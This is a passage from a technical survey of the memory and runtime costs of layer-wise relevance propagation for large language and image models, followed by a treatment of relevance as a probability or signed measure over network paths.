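During the backward product, the GPU adds each term to a running total and then discards the term, so the full set of messages never exists in memory.

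For one token and one expanding matrix, $z$ and $s$ have 28,672 entries each, and $c$ and $R'$ have 8,192 each. Together they take about 147 kB, roughly 3,200 times less than the messages. The program also need not store $z$ during the forward pass, because the first step recomputes it from $a$. In convolutional layers, Montavon and colleagues compute the two products with a software library's existing forward and backward functions, so LRP runs on code that is already optimised.

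The rule still affects memory use. The code of Montavon and colleagues copies each layer and removes the negative weights from the copy before the first step. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the copy of one expanding matrix takes 470 MB. This matters little if the program deletes the copy after use, but keeping such copies for all layers would take up to another 140 GB. The gamma rule also needs altered weights, while the epsilon rule uses the original ones.

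### How each cost grows

The next table assumes that the inner width grows in proportion to the width, and that the program explains one output at a time.

| Cost | Number of layers | Width | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Proportional | Square | No effect |
| Stored activations | Proportional | Proportional | Proportional |
| Attention matrices, if kept | Proportional | Only through the number of heads | Square |
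| Messages, if written out for one layer at a time | No effect | Square | Proportional |

Context length therefore determines what takes the most memory. In the example, the attention matrices begin to take more memory than all other stored activations combined at about 2,800 tokens. At 8,192 tokens, the attention matrices would take 687 GB and the other stored activations 236 GB, while the weights would still take 140 GB.

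The number of outputs explained affects memory only if the program handles them at the same time. A difference between two logits is a single output and needs one backward pass. Separate explanations can run one after another in the same memory, but this takes more time. *READ* illustrates this with two gradient methods on its largest model. Layer-CAM used one backward pass, peaked at 6.17 GB and took 0.23 seconds, while Integrated Gradients used 16 backward passes, peaked at 5.98 GB and took 2.05 seconds.

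Running explanations in parallel saves time but multiplies the working memory, as in Tan and colleagues' packed backward passes. They also needed fewer passes because they dropped every target whose relevance fell below a threshold.

A program can also waste memory at the output by computing logits for the whole vocabulary at every position. *StreamBP* (2025) shows memory use jumping at this step when training Qwen3, which has a very large vocabulary. With about 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary, 4,096 positions and 4 bytes per number, the logits take 2.5 GB and their gradients another 2.5 GB. Explaining one next-token prediction requires the logits at only one position, which take about 0.6 MB.

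### What explanation adds to inference

Plain inference must also hold all the weights, but it keeps no activations for a backward pass. In the example, it uses at most about 1.5 GB for the current layer's twelve arrays and 2.1 GB for its attention matrices, so its peak is about 144 GB. A model generating text also keeps the keys and values of every layer to avoid recomputing them for each new token. At full width these would take 11 GB. An explanation that stores everything adds about 286 GB to the 144 GB of a single forward pass, and nearly all of the increase comes from keeping data for 80 layers instead of one.

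*FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports that a forward pass of Qwen3-8B, a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, peaks at 104.5 KiB per token above the weights, which is only 0.44 GB at 4,096 tokens. One hidden state takes 8 KiB per token in this model, so storing just one for each of its 36 layers would take 288 KiB per token, almost three times the forward peak.

### Measured memory

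Published measurements of peak memory are hard to compare because they include different things. The clearest ones for LRP come from *READ*, which ran an LRP method called MambaLRP on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, with one video clip at a time and 4 bytes per number. The figures include the weights. On the largest model, a forward pass alone peaked at 0.51 GB. Computing an explanation peaked at 7.52 GB and took 0.18 seconds with the team's own faster version of the code, compared with 6.59 GB and 19.8 seconds with the original version.

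The measured memory also grew with depth and width as predicted. The three models have 24 blocks of width 192, 24 of width 384 and 32 of width 576, so the product of depth and width doubles from each model to the next. The memory that MambaLRP needed beyond a forward pass roughly doubled too, from 1.74 to 3.46 to 7.01 GB.

In language models, the weights can take up so much memory that they hide the extra memory a backward pass needs. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) introduces a method closely related to LRP that carries the direction of one output token backward through the model in a single pass. The paper compares it with activation patching, which needs only forward passes, on A100 GPUs with 40 GB. On Llama 3.1 8B, answering questions about short passages, the backward method peaked at 17.5 GB and patching at 15.6 GB. The weights account for nearly all of the 15.6 GB, so the backward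 method used several times as much memory as patching for everything else. The paper describes the two as comparable, which is fair for someone choosing a GPU. Across four models, the backward method needed 1.5 to 2.2 GB more than patching on this task. It was also about 40 times faster on Llama 3.1 8B.

With a small model and a short input, total memory can stay close to the size of the weights. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) reports a peak of 2.62 GB for Llama 3.2 1B on an 80 GB H100, using SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The model's weights take about 2.5 GB at 2 bytes per number. Larger batches and longer inputs raise the total. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), which tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, found that computing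 gradients took more GPU memory than ordinary evaluation, even with a smaller batch.

Some published memory figures overstate what LRP would need because they come from programs that also compute a gradient for every weight. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak of 13.8 GB for such a program on Qwen2.5-3B, against 7.4 GB for a method that uses only forward passes. The weights and their gradients took 6.23 GB each, which leaves about 1.3 GB for activations and everything else. An LRP program can also end up storing weight gradients it doesn't need, since automatic differentiation may compute them unless the user turns them off. On the 70-billion-parameter model, they would take an extra 140 GB.

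Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on LLaMA 2-70B using four A100 GPUs with 160 GB in total. They could not use blockwise attention because their program needed access to the attention weights, but they did recompute activations instead of storing them all. AttnLRP still ran out of memory before reaching the full context of 4,096 tokens, while a method that only perturbs the input and runs forward passes could handle it. The margin was small because the model's weights left only about 20 GB for everything else. One layer's attention matrices take 2.1 GB, and the relevance scores of the attention weights take another 2.1 GB.

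## Saving memory without changing the result

In the 70-billion-parameter example, 290 of the 430 GB hold activations and attention matrices that only the backward pass needs. A program can avoid storing almost all of them and still compute the same relevances, apart from rounding errors when a GPU adds numbers in a different order. Because sampling introduces errors, it is worth using only if it saves memory beyond what these exact methods save.

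### Checkpointing

The standard method is checkpointing. In *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (2016), Chen, Xu and colleagues adapted it to deep networks from older work on automatic differentiation. The program divides the $N$ layers into $k$ segments and, during the forward pass, stores only the input of each segment. The backward pass starts with the last segment. The program runs that segment forward again from its stored input, this time keeping all its activations, and propagates relevance back through it. It then discards the activations and moves to the preceding segment.

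At any moment the program holds $k$ segment inputs and the activations of $N/k$ layers. If a segment input takes as much memory as a layer's activations, the total is proportional to $k + N/k$. This is smallest at $k = \sqrt{N}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{N}$. With 80 layers and nine segments, the program stores the equivalent of about 18 layers instead of 80. Every layer runs forward twice, which adds one forward pass. Chen and colleagues used this method to cut the memory of a 1,000-layer image network from 48 to 7 GB.

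*Know What You Need* (Ahmed and Oyallon, 2026) puts the extra computation from checkpointing at up to 33 percent for training. (The paper's own method recomputes only part of each layer, which is faster but gives approximate gradients.) For LRP, the increase is about 50 percent. A backward pass in training takes about as much computation as two forward passes, one for the derivatives of the activations and one for those of the weights. LRP doesn't need the weight derivatives, so an explanation takes about as much computation as two forward passes without checkpointing and three with it.

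*A Survey on Memory-Efficient Transformer-Based Model Training in AI for Science* (2025) stresses that the choice of checkpoints matters. Dividing a transformer's $N$ layers into $\sqrt{N}$ segments uses more memory than necessary, because a segment's input is much smaller than a layer's activations. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the input is one hidden state of 67 MB, while a layer's twelve arrays take 1.5 GB, about 22 times as much. (This excludes the attention matrices, which have a separate remedy.) The best number of segments is then about $\sqrt{80 \times 22} \approx 42$, or roughly two layers per segment. With 40 segments, the program needs 5.7 GB, of which 2.7 GB is for the checkpoints and 3 GB is for the two layers being processed. With nine segments, it would need 13.9 GB.

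A simpler version stores the output of every layer. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) describes it for fine-tuning and gives its main memory use as $2sbhL$ bytes for $s$ tokens, $b$ prompts, width $h$ and $L$ layers. In the example, this is 5.4 GB, and the layer being processed brings the total to 6.9 GB. Memory grows in proportion to depth rather than its square root, but each extra layer adds only 67 MB.

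This complicates the claims about LXT, the AttnLRP library. Achtibat and colleagues report that LRP with checkpointing takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Their table gives memory as $O(\sqrt{N})$ in the number of layers, but their text describes the growth as logarithmic. Only the square root is consistent with two forward passes. LXT's documentation also gives $O(\sqrt{N})$ memory, along with $O(1)$ computation, meaning a fixed number of passes. However, the instructions in LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* are just to switch on the model's built-in checkpointing. If that stores one hidden state per layer, memory grows linearly with depth. According to the quickstart, checkpointing also does not yet work with LXT's graph tracing, which automatically replaces a model's operations with LRP versions.

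Logarithmic memory is possible with more recomputation. The program stores only the state halfway through the network, then treats each half the same way, recursively. Chen and colleagues show that the number of stored states then grows with $\log_2 N$ and the forward computation with $N \log N$. For 80 layers, this method takes 320 layer evaluations, or four forward passes, and stores at most seven states besides the input. Peak activation memory falls to about 2.1 GB.

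In the extreme case, the program stores nothing but the model's input. It runs all 80 layers to process the last one, then the first 79 to process the one before, and so on:

$$80 + 79 + \dots + 1 = \frac{80 \times 81}{2} = 3{,}240 \text{ layer evaluations.}$$

Full recomputation takes as much computation as 40.5 forward passes. It needs about 1.6 GB of memory to hold one layer's activations, the input and the current relevance vector. Repeated halving needs only 0.5 GB more and a tenth of the evaluations, so full recomputation is rarely worthwhile.

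### Activations the backward pass does not need

In the modified-gradient form, a program can discard the inputs of linear layers with fixed weights and never recompute them, because only the derivatives with respect to the weights depend on those inputs.

Bhatia and Dangel (2024), in *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, found that PyTorch discards these inputs for fully connected layers but keeps them for convolutions and for batch normalisation in evaluation mode. With the image network ResNet-101, computing the derivative with respect to the input alone took 7.83 GB, the same as computing the derivatives with respect to all weights. Replacing the convolutions with a version that stores less saved almost no memory, because the ReLU before a convolution stores the same numbers as its output. When they also replaced the ReLUs with a version that records only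 which outputs are positive, memory fell to 5.24 GB and the runtime stayed about the same.

In their tests on other image networks, memory use fell by 23 to 38 percent, and they report up to a sixfold reduction with batch normalisation in inference mode. Transformers gain less because PyTorch already handles their fully connected layers well. In a test where only the normalisation layers received gradients, memory use fell by 6 to 21 percent, depending on the model.

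The propagation rule determines how much LRP can discard. In the form given earlier, the z-plus rule requires keeping the ratio $z / z^+$, which is one number for each output of a layer. A program that applies the epsilon rule explicitly, with a nonzero $\epsilon$, also needs the layer's input.

Stop-gradients free more memory. When the divisor of a normalisation layer is held constant, the backward pass needs only one number per token for that layer instead of a whole vector. In the 70-billion-parameter example, AttnLRP's formulas then require only six of the twelve arrays per layer. Four are the queries, keys, values and averaged values in attention. The other two are the expanded vectors in the feed-forward block, from which the program can quickly recompute the activation function's output and the ratio $f(z)/z$. The six arrays take 0.74 GB per layer and 59 GB for the model, half of the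 original 118 GB. CP-LRP doesn't need the values or averaged values, which lowers the total to 48 GB. These figures are derived from the formulas, but an actual program may keep more.

Selective checkpointing recomputes only the fast operations. Chen and colleagues suggested it for image networks, where a program can store the results of convolutions, which are slow, and recompute normalisation, activation functions and pooling. It avoids most of the extra forward pass but saves less memory than checkpointing whole layers.

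### Attention in blocks

The attention matrices are the remaining large item, at 172 GB in the example. FlashAttention, a widely used GPU program for attention, never holds a full matrix in the GPU's main memory. It processes the keys and values in blocks and keeps only the averaged values and one normalising number per query and head. In the backward pass, it rebuilds each block of attention weights from the queries and keys. In the example, the normalising numbers take about 1 MB per layer at 4 bytes each. Ahmed and Oyallon call the overhead of recomputation negligible, because the most important intermediate results stay in the GPU's fast cache.

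FlashAttention returns ordinary gradients, so LRP can use it only where a rule is a simple change to those gradients. The rules given earlier show that this holds for both AttnLRP and CP-LRP. Let $\nabla_Q$, $\nabla_K$ and $\nabla_V$ be the gradients that FlashAttention returns when it receives the ratio $R/O$ at the attention output. The ratios that LRP passes on are then

| Method | Queries | Keys | Values |
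|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0 | 0 | $\nabla_V$ |
| AttnLRP | $\tfrac{1}{4} \nabla_Q$ | $\tfrac{1}{4} \nabla_K$ | $\tfrac{1}{2} \nabla_V$ |

For AttnLRP, the equal split between attention weights and values halves the gradient of each. The softmax rule uses the ordinary gradient, so the factor of one half passes through it. The split between queries and keys then halves the gradient again. The program only has to multiply three arrays by constants, so it needs no new GPU code.

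The explicit form with a nonzero $\epsilon$ cannot use FlashAttention in this way, because its rule for the product of queries and keys divides by individual attention scores plus $\epsilon$. An analysis that needs the relevance of individual attention weights, for example to study what one head attends to, cannot use it either. Both cases require either the full matrices or a custom GPU program, which Achtibat and colleagues list as future work. In their test on LLaMA 2-70B, avoiding the matrices might have freed enough memory to reach the full context.

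### Weights and activations in slower memory

None of these methods reduces the 140 GB of weights, but a program can keep them in the computer's main memory and copy each layer to the GPU when it is needed. This technique, called offloading, can also move checkpoints to main memory or disk. It leaves the arithmetic unchanged, but Ahmed and Oyallon warn that repeated transfers can make it inefficient in practice.

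LRP is better suited to offloading than training is, because the weights never change, so the program need not copy them back from the GPU. Suppose it checkpoints every layer and copies the next layer's weights to the GPU while it processes the current one. In the example, the GPU then holds about 5 GB: two layers of weights (3.5 GB) and one layer of activations (1.5 GB). Each layer's weights are copied to the GPU twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass with its recomputation. Including the checkpoints, the transfers total about 290 GB.

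The transfers take about 12 seconds at 25 GB per second, a plausible rate for a current connection. The weighted sums in two forward passes and one backward pass need about $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ operations, which take 17 seconds on a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. Much of the copying could therefore happen while the GPU is computing. By this calculation, a computer with a consumer GPU and about 150 GB of main memory should be able to run exact LRP on a 70-billion-parameter model in about half a minute per explanation.

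Processing many prompts together improves the ratio of computation to copying time. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* proposes loading one layer at a time onto the GPU, running it on the whole dataset and writing the activations to disk, which reduces GPU memory to roughly that of one layer. The method is meant for fine-tuning a small side network, so it needs only a forward pass through the large model. For LRP, the program would have to load the layers again in reverse order. Short prompts gain the most from batching, since copying a layer takes as long for 100 tokens as for 4,096.

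### Lower precision

Storing each number in fewer bytes saves memory in every part of the computation, but it changes the result. For activations and relevances, the change seems small. Arras and colleagues used 8 bytes per number for most of their attributions and 2 bytes (bfloat16) for those of Llama 3.2 3B. They report that precision had almost no effect on how well the scores identified the subject of a verb. Individual scores may still change, especially where large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

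Compressing the weights to 4 bits each is a bigger step. It limits each weight to one of 16 levels within its group and shrinks the 70 billion weights from 140 to about 35 GB. LXT's documentation gives a working example with Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters and would need some 93 GB at 2 bytes each. In 4-bit form, with checkpointing, it runs in about 30 GB. The documentation advises accumulating the relevances in bfloat16 to prevent numerical errors.

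The rounded model computes a slightly different function from the original and produces different logits. LRP can explain the rounded model exactly, and that explanation is the right one if the rounded model is in use. As an explanation of the original model, it is an approximation of unknown quality. Achtibat and colleagues list how such compression affects attributions as an open question.

### DynamicLRP

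*Always Keep Your Promises* presents DynamicLRP, an architecture-independent program, and proves limits on its memory use and running time. When PyTorch runs a model, it records a graph of elementary operations and stores the values needed to compute each operation's derivative. DynamicLRP follows this graph from the output to the inputs and applies an LRP rule at each operation. The latest version of the paper reports that DynamicLRP's rules cover 99.99 percent of the 31,465 operations in 15 test models. The only exception is a weight normalisation step in a speech model.

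LRP sometimes needs values that the derivative does not. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 with respect to either term, so PyTorch does not need to store $a$ and $b$. But DynamicLRP's rule for addition uses their absolute values. The same problem arises with sums, means and several operations that join or split arrays.

DynamicLRP recomputes the missing values with its Promise System, which avoids the extra memory that storing them would take throughout the forward pass. Suppose the graph leads from operation A at the top through B, C and D to E, A needs its input, and the nearest stored value is the output of E. The program creates a promise, a placeholder for relevance that it cannot compute yet, and carries it down the graph. At B, C and D, it records how to run the operation forward and how to propagate relevance through it. At E it finds the stored value, runs D, C and B forward to recover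 A's input, and applies A's rule. It then applies the postponed rules of B, C and D and continues from E. This is a form of checkpointing that uses the values PyTorch already stored as checkpoints.

Branches in real graphs cause two complications. First, a promise may reach another operation that lacks its inputs. The program then creates a second promise and links it to the first, so that recovered values pass up the chain and relevance passes down. Second, a promise may reach an operation that is still waiting for relevance from a different branch, when that branch is itself waiting for the promise. To break this deadlock, the program lets a provisional promise continue downward to fetch the stored value but holds back the relevance until the other branch delivers its share. Every operation therefore passes on relevance exactly once. On later runs with the same architecture, the program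 can reuse the paths it has found.

The paper proves two bounds. Let the graph have $n$ operations and $m$ connections, let $C_f$ and $C_b$ be the costs of the most expensive forward and backward steps, let $P$ be the number of operations that create promises, and let $S$ be the size of the largest stored activation. Then

$$\text{time} = O\big( (C_f + C_b)(n + m) \big), \qquad \text{extra memory} = O(P S) .$$

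The time bound holds because the paths of different promises never overlap, so recomputation runs each operation at most once more, as in ordinary checkpointing. The memory bound holds because each promise stores a fixed number of arrays, none larger than $S$. The proof ends with a slightly different bound, in which the total length of the promise paths replaces $P$. For RoBERTa-large, a language model with 24 layers, the graph has 1,465 operations and 243 promises, whose paths total 438 steps.

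The memory bound limits only what DynamicLRP adds to PyTorch's stored values, not the stored values themselves, and $P$ grows with depth because every transformer layer contains additions. Marking the weights as fixed may also save less memory in DynamicLRP than in the modified-gradient form, because it removes some of the stored values that promises use to recover their inputs.

The table shows the extra memory measured on two image models. Zennit is another LRP library. Quality is the gap in the same kind of removal test that You and colleagues used, applied here to parts of an image (larger is better).

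| Model and program | Peak memory | Explanations per second | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Zennit | 1.4 GB | 29.4 | 1.69 |
| VGG-16, DynamicLRP | 2.3 GB | 21.8 | 1.77 |
| ViT-B-16, AttnLRP | 0.96 GB | 6.0 | 1.46 |
| ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP | 1.6 GB | 9.7 | 1.46 |

DynamicLRP needed about two thirds more memory than the specialised program in both cases. It was slower on VGG-16 and faster on ViT-B-16, an image transformer. The memory figures for ViT-B-16 may not be fully comparable, because the programs probably ran with different settings. Plain gradient times input took 2.1 GB in the same comparison, more than twice as much as AttnLRP, although the two computations are nearly the same.

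The quality results on language models are mixed. On Llama 3.2 1B, DynamicLRP scored lower than AttnLRP both on film reviews (3.18 against 3.73) and on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles (2.59 against 3.16). The paper suggests that DynamicLRP spreads relevance more evenly over tokens of similar influence, while sharp peaks score higher on the test. The choice of rules may also be a cause, since DynamicLRP used the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ in these tests, whereas Achtibat and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule for language models. The Promise System itself should not affect quality, because it changes only the timing of each relevance computation.

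In question answering, the token that DynamicLRP scored highest was part of the correct answer in 93.7 percent of cases for RoBERTa-large and 95.1 percent for Flan-T5-large. Integrated Gradients reached 35.3 and 79.8 percent for the same models. This measure also depends on how often the model answers correctly, according to the paper.

### Memory and runtime compared

Except for the last row, the figures in this table are calculations for the 70-billion-parameter model with 4,096 tokens, and they include the weights. All rows except the first assume that attention runs in blocks. The runtime counts the backward pass as one forward pass.

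| Method | Peak GPU memory | Runtime in forward passes | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 430 GB | 2 | Yes |
| Attention in blocks | 258 GB | Slightly over 2 | Yes |
| Keep only the six arrays AttnLRP needs | 199 GB | Slightly over 2 | Yes |
| Checkpoint every second layer | 146 GB | 3 | Yes |
| Repeated halving | 142.1 GB | 5 | Yes |
| Recompute every layer from the input | 141.6 GB | 41.5 | Yes |
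| Checkpoint every layer, with weights and checkpoints in main memory | About 5 GB | 3, plus 290 GB of transfers | Yes |
| Checkpoint every second layer, with 4-bit weights | 41 GB | 3, plus time to unpack the weights | Only for the rounded model |
| DynamicLRP (measured on two image models) | 1.6 to 1.7 times that of specialised LRP programs | 0.6 to 1.35 times their runtime | Yes, for its own rules |

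## Relevance as a distribution over paths

The exact methods propagate relevance through whole layers, so they need the activations of whole layers. When no share of relevance is negative, a program can instead estimate relevance by sampling random paths. Each path runs from the output down to an input through connected units, with one unit per layer. An input's relevance is then the output score times the probability that a random path ends at that input.

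### Shares as transition probabilities

Number the layers from 0 at the input to $L$ at the output, and let $i_l$ be a unit in layer $l$. Write $p(j \mid k)$ for the share of unit $k$'s relevance that goes to unit $j$ in the layer below. A propagation rule then has the form $R_j = \sum_k p(j \mid k) R_k$. Replacing $R_k$ by the same formula one layer higher, and repeating this up to the output with its score $y$, gives

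$$R_{i_0} = \sum_{i_1} p(i_0 \mid i_1) R_{i_1} = \sum_{i_1, i_2} p(i_0 \mid i_1)\, p(i_1 \mid i_2) R_{i_2} = \dots = y \sum_{i_1, \dots, i_{L-1}} \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(i_{l-1} \mid i_l) ,$$

where $i_L$ is the output being explained. Each term of the last sum belongs to one path and is the product of the shares along it.

Now suppose that no share is negative. The shares of a unit sum to one, so they form a probability distribution over the units below. Imagine a walker who starts at the output and moves down one layer at a time, choosing each next unit with these probabilities. The choice depends only on the walker's current unit, which makes the walk a Markov chain, and the probability of a whole path is the product of its shares. Adding up the paths that end at input $i$ therefore gives

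$$P(\text{walker ends at } i) = \frac{R_i}{y} .$$

A hidden unit's relevance, divided by $y$, is the probability that the walker passes through that unit. This follows from stopping the argument at a higher layer.

The small network has four paths. Under the z-plus rule, they carry the following relevance:

| Path | Product of shares | Probability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y \to h_1 \to x_1$ | 2/3 × 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |
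| $y \to h_1 \to x_2$ | 2/3 × 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| $y \to h_2 \to x_1$ | 1/3 × 1 | 1/3 | 2 |
| $y \to h_2 \to x_2$ | 1/3 × 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three possible paths end at $x_1$, so its relevance is 4, and $x_2$ gets the remaining 2, as before.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, developed this process from a model of human visual attention. That model selects winning units deterministically in each layer, from the top layer down, and produces a binary map. Zhang and colleagues made the selection random. The process draws each new winner from the units that feed the current winner through positive weights, with probabilities proportional to activation times weight. For non-negative activations, this is the z-plus rule. A unit's score is its marginal winning probability, the chance that it wins at some point.

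They show that the process is an absorbing Markov chain, which always ends in a final state, here a unit of the lowest layer, and that a unit's score is the expected number of visits to it. In a network without loops, a walker visits a unit at most once, so this number equals the probability of a visit. Their program computes the probabilities exactly, without sampling, layer by layer, using the same four operations as LRP.

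In real networks, a walk can also end early or get stuck. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, treat each bias as an extra input with value 1, so a path may end there. On the image network VGG-16, biases received 16 percent of the output on average under z-plus. A walk gets stuck at a unit with no positive contributions, because z-plus divides relevance in proportion to them. This is rare in ReLU networks, where such a unit is usually inactive and receives no relevance. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image network whose hidden values take both signs, z-plus lost a median of 45 percent of the output. Gibaru and Nyiri restore conservation by dividing relevance at such units in proportion to the negative contributions, which keeps the shares non-negative and lets the walk continue.

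### Negative shares

The path formula holds for shares of any sign. Under LRP-0, the four products in the small network are 1/3, 1/3, 1 and −2/3. They still sum to one, and multiplying them by 6 and summing over the paths to each input gives relevances of 8 and −2. But the shares of $h_2$ are 3 and −2, so they cannot be a walker's step probabilities.

Such an assignment of numbers to paths is a signed measure. Like a probability distribution, it gives a set of paths the sum of its members' values, but some of those values are negative. In the example, the paths carry 10 units of positive relevance and 4 of negative relevance, for a total of 6. A program can sample paths in proportion to the absolute values of their relevance and correct for the signs afterwards, but the cancellation between positive and negative terms then adds to the random error.

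The cancellation can grow with depth. Under the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a unit passes on up to three times its relevance in absolute terms, two parts positive and one negative. Gibaru and Nyiri therefore bound the total absolute relevance at the inputs by $3^L$ times the output, where $L$ is the length of the longest path. On ConvNeXt-Tiny they measured a median of 21 times the output, which is far below the bound but still means that a lot of relevance cancels. Signed shares also occur under the epsilon rule, under the gamma rule unless $\gamma$ is very large, and in the linear layers of AttnLRP and CP-LRP, so the usual rules for language models do not define a walker.

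Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, take the signed measure as the definition of relevance. Their measure assigns zero to the empty set of paths and one to the set of all paths, and it adds up over sets that do not overlap. The relevance of some chosen units is the measure of all paths through them. Conditional relevance is a ratio, as in probability theory:

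$$R(A \mid B) = \frac{R(A, B)}{R(B)} \quad \text{if } R(B) \neq 0 .$$

The rules for adding and multiplying probabilities also apply to relevance, but relevance values can be negative or greater than 1. Under LRP-0, $x_2$ receives a relevance of 2 through $h_1$ and −4 through $h_2$, for a total of −2. Given $x_2$, the conditional relevance of $h_1$ is therefore −1 and that of $h_2$ is 2.

### Rules as transition laws

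Gibaru and Nyiri describe the same division between signed and non-negative rules through relative entropy. Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it is zero only if they are equal. They start from a reference, a number $\rho_{jk}$ for every connection, computed from the forward pass. Dividing by the total at the upper unit gives a backward transition law:

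$$K_{jk} = \frac{\rho_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} \rho_{j'k}} .$$

They then consider every flow of relevance along the connections that starts with $y$ at the output and conserves relevance at every hidden unit. They prove that, as long as no total is zero, exactly one of these flows has zero relative entropy to $K$. This flow sends $K_{jk} R_k$ from $k$ to $j$, which is an LRP rule. Using the contributions $a_j w_{jk}$ as the reference gives LRP-0, and keeping only their positive parts gives z-plus. A suitably weighted combination of positive and negative parts gives the alpha-beta rule.

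The theorem gives LRP an easy optimisation problem. Its minimum is always zero because a flow that follows $K$ automatically conserves relevance, so there is no trade-off between following $K$ and conserving relevance. Someone still has to choose the reference, and Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem neither determines which one to use nor guarantees a faithful explanation.

The distinction between non-negative and signed references is useful for sampling. If the reference is non-negative, the relative entropy compares two probability distributions over whole backward paths. If it is signed, the ordinary formula can give a negative value, which relative entropy should never have. For example, if the reference shares are 2 and −1 and a unit instead passes on 2/3 and 1/3, the result is $-\log 3$. Gibaru and Nyiri fix this by comparing absolute values and constraining the signs, but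 their formula no longer compares distributions over paths.

They also propose a rule, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, whose optimisation does involve a trade-off. It searches for the conservative flow closest to the reference on every connection, instead of matching only the proportions at each unit. On VGG-16 it took 22 seconds per image, against 0.16 for z-plus, and did worse in a removal test that blurs image patches, with a gap of 0.329 against 0.431. Its result also changes if one multiplies a hidden unit by a constant and divides its outgoing weights by the same constant, even though this leaves the network's function unchanged.

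In the same tests, LRP-0 reached a gap of only 0.053, so z-plus was far better at finding patches that matter. But the tests also show a drawback of non-negative shares, which *When Explanations Lie* predicts. Z-plus ranked the pixels almost identically for the predicted class and the second-ranked class, with a correlation of 1.00, against 0.76 for LRP-0.

Zhang and colleagues had already tried to counter this by subtraction. To explain "elephant", they construct an artificial "non-elephant" output by reversing the signs of all the weights, then subtract its map of winning probabilities from the elephant's. Because the probabilities depend linearly on the starting distribution, they can subtract just below the output and propagate only the difference down. In an image with a zebra and an elephant, this removed most of the zebra from the elephant's map. The difference can be negative, so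 it can't be sampled directly, but a program could sample the two distributions separately. In a deep network, however, the two may be nearly equal, which would make their difference hard to estimate.

### Joint relevance of several units

A single backward pass gives each unit's individual relevance, but not how much of an input's relevance comes through a particular hidden unit. In the path table, $x_1$ has a relevance of 4, of which 2 comes through $h_1$. This 2 is the joint relevance of $h_1$ and $x_1$.

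The number of joint relevances grows exponentially with depth. The 70-billion-parameter model has 28,672 inner units in each of its 80 feed-forward blocks, or about 2.3 million per token. Choosing one unit in every layer gives about $10^{356}$ combinations.

Researchers first encountered this problem in graph neural networks, which hold a vector for each node of a graph and update it from the node's neighbours. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) used walks as the unit of explanation. A walk is an ordered sequence of edges connecting nodes in consecutive layers. Walks can express combinations that scores for single nodes miss. For example, a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations may respond to a nitro group attached to a carbon ring but not to any of the atoms alone.

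The score of such a group is the sum of the relevance of all walks that stay inside it. With $|S|$ nodes and $L$ layers, the number of these walks grows as $|S|^L$. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, showed how to compute the sum without listing them. A walk's relevance factorises like the joint probability of a Markov chain, so each sum can move inside the product, next to the factors it affects. This gives an ordinary backward pass that discards relevance outside the group at every layer and takes time proportional to $L|S|^2$. For non-negative shares, it computes the probability that a walker never leaves the group, but it also works for signed shares because it uses only sums and products. With a group of five nodes and a seven-layer network, it reduced the runtime from 142 seconds to 0.01 seconds.

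The normalized relevance measure extends this to any choice of units in any layers. Xiong and colleagues prove that a backward pass restricted to the chosen units gives their joint relevance under this measure. Ordinary LRP is the special case that restricts the pass only at the output. The proof assumes that no connection skips a layer, but one can rewrite networks with skip connections to fit by copying values from layer to layer.

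They tested joint relevance against the effect of removing units. For two sets $A$ and $B$ in different layers, they compared it with

$$f(x) - f(x \setminus A) - f(x \setminus B) + f(x \setminus A, B) ,$$

where $f(x \setminus A)$ is the output without the units in $A$. This isolates the effect that depends on both sets. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.95 for joint relevance and 0.46 for the sum of the separate relevances. For sets in three layers, the figures were 0.45 and 0.01. For channels of VGG-16, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.53, while the sum had practically none. Joint relevance thus adds real information, but it predicts interactions less well in larger networks and over more layers.

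Each restricted pass covers only one combination. Gibaru and Nyiri found a cheaper method for a common special case, the joint relevance of one region of the input with every hidden unit. Let $q_k$ be the probability that a walker at unit $k$ ends in the region. It is 1 for inputs inside the region and 0 for the others, and one pass up the network gives the rest:

$$q_k = \sum_j p(j \mid k)\, q_j .$$

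The joint relevance of unit $k$ and the region is $R_k q_k$, so one backward pass and one forward pass are enough to compute it for all units. In 200 photographs of cats and dogs, the animal's head covered 21 percent of the image and accounted for 42 percent of the output (both medians). Half of the head's relevance passed through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. These figures describe where z-plus sends relevance, and Gibaru and Nyiri point out that the figures are not a causal test of the channels.

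### Finding the strongest paths

If nobody knows in advance which combination matters, a program can search for it. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) replaces the sums of the backward pass with maxima. At each unit, the program stores only the strongest partial path from the output and that path's last step. When the pass ends, it traces the best path back. This is the Viterbi algorithm, a standard way to find the most probable sequence of states in a Markov chain.

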